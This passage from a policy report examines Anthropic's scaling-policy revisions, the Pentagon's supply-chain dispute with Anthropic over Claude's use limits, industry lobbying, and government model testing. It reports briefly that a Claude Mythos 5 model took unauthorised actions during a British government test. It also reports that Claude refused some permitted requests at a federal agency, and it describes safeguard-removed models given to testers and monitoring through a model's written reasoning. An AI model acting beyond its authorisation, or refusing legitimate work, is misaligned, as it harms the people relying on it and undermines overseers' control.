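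Mowshowitz's main complaint was that people had relied on the promise. He reproduced a 2023 exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked a critic for doubting when the company would pause. Hubinger quoted the policy's words, "we commit to pause", and pointed to its promise that, by the time the company reached ASL-3, it would set the conditions for stopping after that level. That promise appears to be the rule Anthropic dropped in version 2.1, two months before it activated ASL-3. Oliver Habryka, another critic, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

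Anthropic's defenders correctly reply that it had always reserved the right to change the policy, and Karnofsky says he never saw a unilateral pause as one of the policy's goals. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise, and Thomas said statements by the company's employees in 2023 and 2024, including his own, had shown poor judgement. Habryka thought the old policy unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but he wanted the company to answer for having made the promise.

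Critics also objected to the likely effect on other companies. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic's endorsement of racing would make its rivals less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and Williams and Freund feared that rivals would weaken their frameworks without adding any transparency. Fudenberg and Koh's model makes this plausible, since it shows that a firm may race only because it expects the other to. Karnofsky answered that no frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy anyway, so Anthropic lost little by admitting this.

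Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, had a different objection to the policy. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that Anthropic had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of harms from existing chatbots, and was now dropping a "veneer of safety". In her view, the pause commitment had protected the public from very little.

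### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it stated that it could still pause in situations that Appendix A did not cover. Anthropic said this had also been true of version 3.0 and that readers had asked for clearer wording. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), states that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent, and no test result obliges Anthropic to act on it.

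Version 3.2, on 29 April, strengthened outside supervision. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, the reviewers need the Trust's approval, and Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly.

Version 3.3, on 26 May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it could significantly help an expert team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new threshold requires greater ability, as the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit, but it lowers the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19.

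Anthropic rewrote the AI research threshold twice, which matters more because both of its remaining promises to delay depend on that threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research makes AI progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be, so that two years' progress happens in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

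In version 3.4, on 8 July, Anthropic added that progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much to the research. For example, that rate might have been ninefold a year, and AI might now be keeping progress at ninefold when it would otherwise have slowed to threefold. This is double the expected speed, since 3 × 3 = 9, so it could have counted under version 3.1. It doesn't count under version 3.4, which would require 81-fold progress (9 × 9). Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect a runaway acceleration, not steady progress. But with this change, AI could be doing much of the work of AI research without triggering either promise.

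The other changes in version 3.4 were smaller and mixed. Anthropic must now disclose when it has removed material from a public Risk Report, but it has to show the complete report to only 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read it.

### A pause without a commitment

Anthropic did stop training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The pause followed two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government test. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after a similar incident.

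These pauses are evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never stop after dropping its promise. Mowshowitz had said in April that he would admit he was wrong if the company paused for an extended period at a significant cost, though it is unclear whether several weeks qualifies. But Anthropic chose when to stop and resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable limits on its pace, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for companies to slow down together, which is consistent with its argument that restraint works only if rivals share it.

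### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, wrote that the non-profit Center for AI Safety had led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

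The signatories hold different views of AI. They include Nate Soares, whose institute warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster development under the name Beff Jezos. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI, also signed. Their agreement shows how widely people distrusted Anthropic's image, but they may not all have wanted the pause commitment back.

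The charge that Anthropic had weakened its pledges is accurate. The company announced the February revision and explained it publicly, so "quietly" is unfair to that change. The word better fits the smaller changes of 2025, which Anthropic recorded in a changelog and called minor.

At Anthropic's stock market debut the next day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He was not replying directly to the statement and did not address the weakened pledges.

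Eight months after it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic still warned investors that its position on AI safety could hurt it in Washington. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company listed political backlash and disproportionate regulatory action among the risks of that position.

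## Federal contracts and the dispute over Anthropic's use limits

Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the US military could use Claude in the same week that it removed its pause commitment. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal business. This is the clearest example of the government using its power as a customer against an AI company's policy, though officials were attacking Anthropic's usage policy, which is separate from its safety framework.

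### Usage policies and safety frameworks

A usage policy is the part of a contract that tells customers what they may not do with a model.

| | Safety framework | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it restricts | The developer | The developer's customers |
| What it governs | Testing, training, security and release | What customers do with a model once they have it |
| When it applies | When a model nears or reaches a capability threshold | As soon as the customer agrees to it |
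| What the developer risks by keeping it | Delay, and falling behind rivals | Losing customers who want the forbidden use |

A company can build restrictions into an AI model as well as set them in a usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy.

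The military used a separate version called Claude Gov, whose monitoring software records only risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. Lin found that the military's usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the military did with Claude.

### The contract and the two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

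Anthropic had already relaxed its usual terms for the military. By January 2026, its usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a human decision.

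In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake would be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to.

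On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services. This made the term Anthropic was resisting a requirement for any developer that wanted the Pentagon's business.

The Pentagon had a reasonable argument about who should be in charge. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, later said Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander can't safely plan an operation that depends on calling a supplier for permission. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objected to the operational uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon could have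 avoided that uncertainty by changing suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so.

### The ultimatum and the label

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency.

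Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Biden had used the same law to make developers report their safety tests. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the label and went further, forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

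The formal decision followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo, finished the day before, in which Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party" that might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On 4 March Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft contract.

The penalty threatened far more than the $200 million agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions. The company estimated that, if the full measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon, reducing its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Another developer considering a similar refusal would therefore have to consider the risk of losing every customer that also sells to the government.

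### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its deal for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The deal's safeguards reportedly included a "safety layer". In a memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the issues. Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI, so Amodei was not a neutral judge.

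Hegseth's January rule suggests that OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" term. If so, OpenAI's safeguards depend heavily on what the safety layer can do. A layer that blocks forbidden requests could be stronger than Anthropic's prohibitions, which were only written terms. But it would also give OpenAI some power to stop a military task, which the Pentagon said it could not tolerate from Anthropic. A layer that only records activity would avoid that conflict but offer much less protection.

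Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court, in a personal capacity. Lin cites a brief by 38 people working in AI, who feared that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the technology's risks.

### The litigation

The Pentagon relied on two supply chain laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March 2026 and has so far won one and lost the other. The loss came in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

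| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
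| Evidence about the risk | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model the Pentagon has deployed | Restrictions built into Claude had already stopped tasks that government users requested |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

In the California case, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. The government then removed the labels and allowed agencies and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation under the other law. The court reasoned that one company's financial loss mattered less than the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States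 Department of War*.

The judges disagreed about the evidence as well as the law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court, cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. Lin noted that the claim of a dispute was based on an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before it acted that the company had no objection. Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

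By the summer the government's lawyers had shifted from arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use to arguing that it might secretly tamper with the next version. Lin replied that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before approving it. She also doubted that officials believed their own warnings, because several agencies had discussed working with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model. She makes a strong case that sabotage was unlikely, but testing can't guarantee that a model will never refuse an unexpected request in the field. The appeals court was also considering a law with a broader definition of risk.

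The judges' disagreement about motive matters most to other developers. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when the talks failed. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, did not address free speech because she thought the law did not authorise the action.

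Hegseth's threat gives the majority some support, because he made it two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term. But Michael's memo is evidence against the majority's reading. It attributes the increased risk partly to Anthropic behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which should not matter if the contract was the only problem. If the majority is right, even a company that refuses quietly can be excluded, whereas if Lin is right, the greater danger is in refusing publicly. Either way, a company with government customers has a reason to write fewer limits on use into its contracts.

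On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

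For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law. The appeals court did not overturn Lin's separate ruling against the government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported that lawyers at Blank Rome nevertheless advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. If cautious contractors do stop, their decisions may have some of the same effect as the boycott that Lin ruled illegal.

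### Whether the ultimatum caused the framework revision

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its pause commitment, on 24 February, the same day that Hegseth set his deadline. But Holden Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite a year earlier, months before the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions, so the change was probably not a response to Pentagon pressure.

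There is also little evidence for the more plausible claim that the long negotiation affected the revision's timing or final wording. In Judge Lin's account, the two sides argued about surveillance, autonomous weapons and who should decide how the military uses AI. She mentions no request to change the safety framework. Dropping the pause commitment would not have met Hegseth's demand, and two days later Anthropic rejected that demand at great risk to its business. A company trying to appease the Pentagon would more likely have kept the pause commitment, which officials had not mentioned, and given up the limits they objected to.

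Anthropic's two decisions are harder to reconcile. It had justified the new framework by arguing that one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. The same argument applied to military uses, since Hegseth had said that other vendors were available and OpenAI made its deal within days, but Anthropic still refused to loosen its limits.

One explanation is that Anthropic saw the use limits as defining what it was willing to take part in, whatever other companies did. It told the court that giving them up would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. Another is that Anthropic could lose military customers and the revenue they brought but still build frontier models, while a long pause could make it fall behind the leading developers.

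The dispute therefore supports only part of the theory that the government changes company policy through its spending. Spending pressure could help explain changes like Google's removal of its weapons pledge in 2025, but it is a much weaker explanation for why companies loosened rules on testing, security or pauses.

### Neutrality as a condition of purchase

The July 2025 order against "top-down ideological bias" gave the government another way to influence developers through its purchases. Its neutrality condition applies to a model's answers and so could affect how a company trains the model, whereas the Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule covers what a customer may do with it. A developer could change its main model for everyone or build a separate version for the government. Claude Gov shows that a separate version is practical, so a federal purchasing condition need not change what the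 public gets.

Officials could interpret bias very broadly, which is a risk for developers. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, although neither limit required Claude to favour a political party or opinion.

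## What companies asked of government

AI companies were also trying to influence the government, which complicates any claim that politics changed their safety policies. If OpenAI or Google helped cause the political turn, its later policy revisions were not simply responses to it. Comparing companies' requests from before and after January 2025 provides a rough test, because a company's requests should have changed if it followed the turn and stayed much the same if it helped cause it.

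### Sam Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators to create an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* called this the centrepiece of his testimony. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, said afterwards that Altman was "night and day" compared with other chief executives.

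Altman returned on 8 May 2025 for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to copy the EU with a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied that it would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). A licence for powerful models is a kind of prior approval, so he was rejecting something close to what he had earlier proposed. When another senator asked whether NIST needed to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

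He still wanted some regulation. He told one Democrat that self-regulation was not enough, but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he "learned more about how the world works". He told another that risk-based rules made sense to him.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes Peter Wildeford's guess that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". There is some evidence for this in the transcript. Altman dropped his prepared remarks, saying Cruz had inspired him to tell a story about growing up with the internet. Few people at the 2025 hearing would have supported a licensing agency. Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential, and Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) noted how far the tone in Congress had moved towards little or no regulation. Even the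 Democrat Brian Schatz said he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style approval.

Cruz also complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported testing requirements and government guidance. His complaint suggests that some politicians were ahead of the companies in seeking the policy change, and it fits poorly with the claim that the industry engineered it.

### Requests made before the turn

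In 2024, while Biden was still president, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers' most advanced models. The AI Now Institute points out that in fifteen months Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision. That dates the change to August 2024, five months before Trump took office.

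Like OpenAI, large parts of the technology industry fought the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they were "very concerned" about its effect on innovation in California. Newsom vetoed the bill.

The institute argues that companies followed a political shift, abandoning their support for regulation as power moved to its opponents. That is hard to reconcile with its other argument, that the fight over SB 1047 "opened the floodgates" for setting regulation against innovation, which would mean companies led the shift. For OpenAI, the dates fit the second account better. A company can oppose a state bill and still want federal regulation, but Altman's answer to Cruz was about the whole country.

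Meta's requests hardly changed. In March 2024 it told the Commerce Department that developers around the world building on American technology would bring "a new era of American technological leadership" (Meta, 2024). Meta was defending open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its policy chief, Nick Clegg, warned that others would fill the gap if the government restricted open models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024).

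A year later Meta told the Trump administration that open models were essential to "win the AI race against China and ensure American AI dominance". The phrase "AI dominance" echoes Trump's January order, but Meta was making the same request as before. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was still arguing that American developers were at a disadvantage against Chinese rivals, including in training data, and that policy should reduce the barriers, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again as Zuckerberg media blitz emphasizes* (2026).

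### The submissions to the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. It said one purpose of the plan was to prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on business, so companies knew which answers would be welcome. The table compares four submissions. The entry for Meta's is based on two summaries, Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* and PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*.

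| Company | Argument about competition | State laws | Testing and federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | America's lead over China "is not wide and is narrowing" | Protect participating companies from state rules on frontier model security | Voluntary testing through a single federal office |
| Google | America's lead "is not assured" | Override state laws that affect frontier models | Voluntary evaluations, with limits on liability and disclosure |
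| Meta | Restricting open models would let Chinese companies set the world's standard | Differing state rules raise costs and stifle innovation | No restrictions on open models |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls would preserve America's lead | Not among the main requests that PYMNTS lists | More government testing, which should become compulsory if evidence shows critical risks |

OpenAI proposed that companies give the government "learnings and access, where appropriate" in exchange for relief from the 781 or more AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year (Lehane, 2025). Lehane, the company's vice president for global affairs, gave SB 1047 as an example of the rules he had in mind, though he acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law. Participating companies would also get classified information about threats and an easier route to government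 contracts.

A month later, OpenAI published the version of its Preparedness Framework that dropped its unconditional promise of government access. If the company hoped to exchange access for legal protection, it had a reason to stop promising access without getting anything in return. OpenAI has never connected the two documents, and a simpler explanation is still that outside testing takes time. But the submission is strong evidence that OpenAI had not lost interest in federal testing.

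In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. It welcomed the change that had begun under the new administration and asked officials to continue it. Google wanted developers not to be responsible for customers' misuse of their models. It also opposed mandatory disclosures that would expose trade secrets or help attackers get around a model's protections.

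To address severe risks, Google wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to develop voluntary evaluations, safety benchmarks and guidelines for "responsible scaling". It also proposed that a developer's home government test the developer's most sensitive models and that other countries accept the results. This would spare Google repeated tests abroad, but it would require a competent US testing body.

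Platformer counted one use of "safety" each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and none in Meta's, and inferred that the companies had absorbed Vance's warning about "hand-wringing". OpenAI's submission in fact uses the word at least three times, which is still few. But vocabulary is a poor guide to what a company wanted. According to Platformer, Anthropic used the word only in connection with the AI Safety Institute, yet it asked for more testing than the others did.

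### The campaign against state laws

State legislation is the issue on which companies most plausibly led the government. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) predicted on 31 March that OpenAI's request for federal preemption (overriding state laws) would start the most important AI policy debate of the year. Just Security listed preemption among the themes common to the submissions, so OpenAI was not alone in asking for it. At the May hearing, Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, also warned against approval requirements "at state levels".

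By August, Texas, California and three other states had passed significant AI laws. OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing both the White House and Congress to block such laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Trump signed his order against state AI laws that December, after the companies had made their requests. But Cruz and other Republicans had their own objections to state regulation and may not have needed persuading.

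Some state legislators also proposed protecting companies from lawsuits. According to the AI Now Institute, a 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let developers certify their own models as safe and use the certificate as a defence in court. OpenAI wanted similar liability protection from the federal government.

### Anthropic's support for binding rules

In its submission, Anthropic (2025) urged the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and said developers "should be required" to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks. It wanted the government to build up its expertise before deciding whether to make testing compulsory. OpenAI, by contrast, had called its own scheme "purely voluntary and optional".

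OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all cited DeepSeek in arguments adapted to an administration worried about China, but Anthropic argued for more oversight. Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta used the Chinese company's success to justify policies they had been lobbying for before DeepSeek was widely known. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's R1 model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was clearly malicious, and gave this as a reason for the government to test models.

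Anthropic welcomed the Action Plan when it appeared in July. The company wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, but that the country still needed strict export controls and transparency standards for AI development.

Some officials resented these requests. In October David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Vance had made a milder version of this argument in Paris, where he said that leading companies might want regulation for their own benefit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks by stressing the company's agreement with the administration and its public praise for several of Trump's executive orders, according to Bloomberg Government's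 *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). He evidently thought that a reputation for wanting more regulation could hurt the company.

Anthropic's support for regulation was also limited before the turn. According to the AI Now Institute, the company first opposed SB 1047, and Amodei later told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. This was a weak endorsement of a narrow bill, but it is still hard to portray Anthropic as having lobbied to end federal oversight.

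### The commitments that left Anthropic's website

In early March 2025, around the time Anthropic sent its submission, People of Color in Tech (2025) reported that the company had removed several Biden-era commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had noticed the change. The deleted text included promises to share information across the industry about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Commitments on AI-generated sexual images remained.

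Anthropic says it describes its work by theme on the current page, updated in July 2026, because its voluntary frameworks overlap considerably. It also says the page shows how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, which would be surprising if it had renounced them. The removal is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic stopped any of this work.

A tidier layout doesn't explain the timing, though, and some of the choices fit a political explanation. The new administration disliked work on bias, whereas sexual deepfakes worried both parties, and Senator Amy Klobuchar told the May hearing that the First Lady supported a bill against them. But the White House had no obvious objection to sharing information about risks, and a company anxious to hide its links to Biden's safety policies would hardly have asked Trump to preserve an institute founded under Biden.

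### Which came first

The companies' submissions can't have caused the first steps of the political turn. Trump's campaign platform had promised to rescind Biden's AI order, and both the rescission and Vance's speech came before the companies made their submissions in March. The submissions could have influenced the Action Plan and the campaign against state laws. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute and testing foreign models for malign influence, and government policy later that year closely resembled both ideas. But these similarities don't show who persuaded whom, because Anthropic also saw its own ideas in the plan, and all the companies were writing to a government that had already announced its goals.

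Lobbying can make politics look like the cause of a change in a company's safety policy when it wasn't. In the earlier worked example, stronger competition was enough on its own to make a company drop its pause commitment. The same company might also lobby against a law requiring pauses so that it stays free to release models. Outsiders would see the government turn against regulation and the company then weaken its policy, even though the company would have weakened it without the political change.

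Alternatively, the extra competition might not be enough to make the company drop its promise unless binding rules also became less likely. If the company's own lobbying made those rules less likely, the political change was decisive, but the company was partly responsible for it.

OpenAI could fit either version. It opposed SB 1047 eight months before it revised its framework, and it asked for protection from similar laws one month before the revision. Google also asked for federal preemption before it loosened its release criteria in September 2025, but after it deleted its weapons pledge. The political turn may have removed the threat of rules that both companies didn't want. Their opposition to those rules doesn't establish that they wanted to weaken their own frameworks, since a company can oppose a law and still keep a voluntary promise.

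The objection is weakest against Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in 2026. Anthropic blamed an anti-regulatory climate and the absence of certain rules. It had done less than its rivals to create that climate, and it had asked for some of those rules.

Altman's more recent statements suggest that he does not only tell each audience what it wants to hear. In September 2026 he called the administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process" and said that working closely with governments would matter more as AI advanced, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). That suited a White House that had regained its interest in oversight, but OpenAI had already asked for voluntary federal testing in March 2025, when the White House was talking mainly about removing burdens. The large change in Altman's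 position was from compulsory licensing to voluntary testing, and he did not return to licensing when Washington became more interested in oversight.

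## Government testing of models after the safety institutes were renamed

Voluntary federal testing already existed when OpenAI and Google asked the White House for it in March 2025. The American and British safety institutes had tested models before release while Biden was president. Both later changed their names, the American one twice, and developers kept giving them access. Most of the American institute's troubles came in 2026, when it lost two directors and the administration restricted what it could publish.

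### How a pre-deployment test works

Government testing starts with an agreement that the developer can refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic reached agreements with the American institute in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The British institute, UK AISI, wrote in an early account of its work that it also had an agreement with the American institute and that the two had begun joint testing. They jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

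The developer then gives the testers an early version of the model, frequently one with "reduced or removed safeguards", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model's refusal to write an attack program doesn't show whether it could write one. Most commercial models, like Claude, combine trained refusals with separate filters that can block a request or an answer.

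For NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which compared a Chinese model with American ones, testers measured ability using versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that had no filters but kept their trained refusals. Any refusal lowers the score, so the result may understate what the model could do for someone who had removed that training. To measure the protections, the testers attacked the public versions of the American models.

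Both institutes put a lot of effort into testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI uses narrow tasks that test particular skills at four levels of difficulty. It also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete a long attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

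The testers give the developer their findings, and the developer decides what to do about them. NIST hopes this will lead to "voluntary product improvements". Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the work can take place in classified facilities. NIST's announcement did not say how much time developers must allow for testing before a release, though a short deadline would probably favour automated tests over a slower search for ways around the safeguards.

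Neither institute has regulatory powers. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to the American testers, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 analysis in the AI policy publication Transformer. A bad test result delays a release only if the developer has promised that it will, or if someone more powerful intervenes. Government testing therefore matters less when companies loosen their safety frameworks, even if the tests don't change.

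### New names and new instructions

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, the same month it refused to sign the Paris summit statement. The institute's later projects are broader than its new name suggests. In late 2025, UK AISI began a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers AI's effect on the economy, how models affect people's emotions and relationships, and whether developers can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning.

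In March 2025, before the US safety institute was renamed, NIST told scientists who worked with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. NIST told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias" instead.

In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The old mission was to help "define and advance the science of AI safety", and the new one was to "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". In his announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been misused, as quoted in CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). CAISI remained inside NIST, which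 called it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing (NIST, 2025).

Lutnick's language marked a bigger change than CAISI's tasks did. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, CAISI was to help write voluntary standards, examine risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons, and work with defence and intelligence agencies. It would also study foreign AI systems and how widely people used them. SSTI, an organisation that promotes regional innovation, noted that CAISI would continue to make voluntary agreements with developers.

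The second American renaming followed an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026 that told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its main tasks, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

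CAISI must concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons given as examples. The examples don't include loss of human control, which ministers in Seoul had named as a danger. CAISI must also represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It therefore has to advise on how dangerous a model is and also argue against some of the rules that might restrict it. This gives foreign officials a reason to check its measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong.

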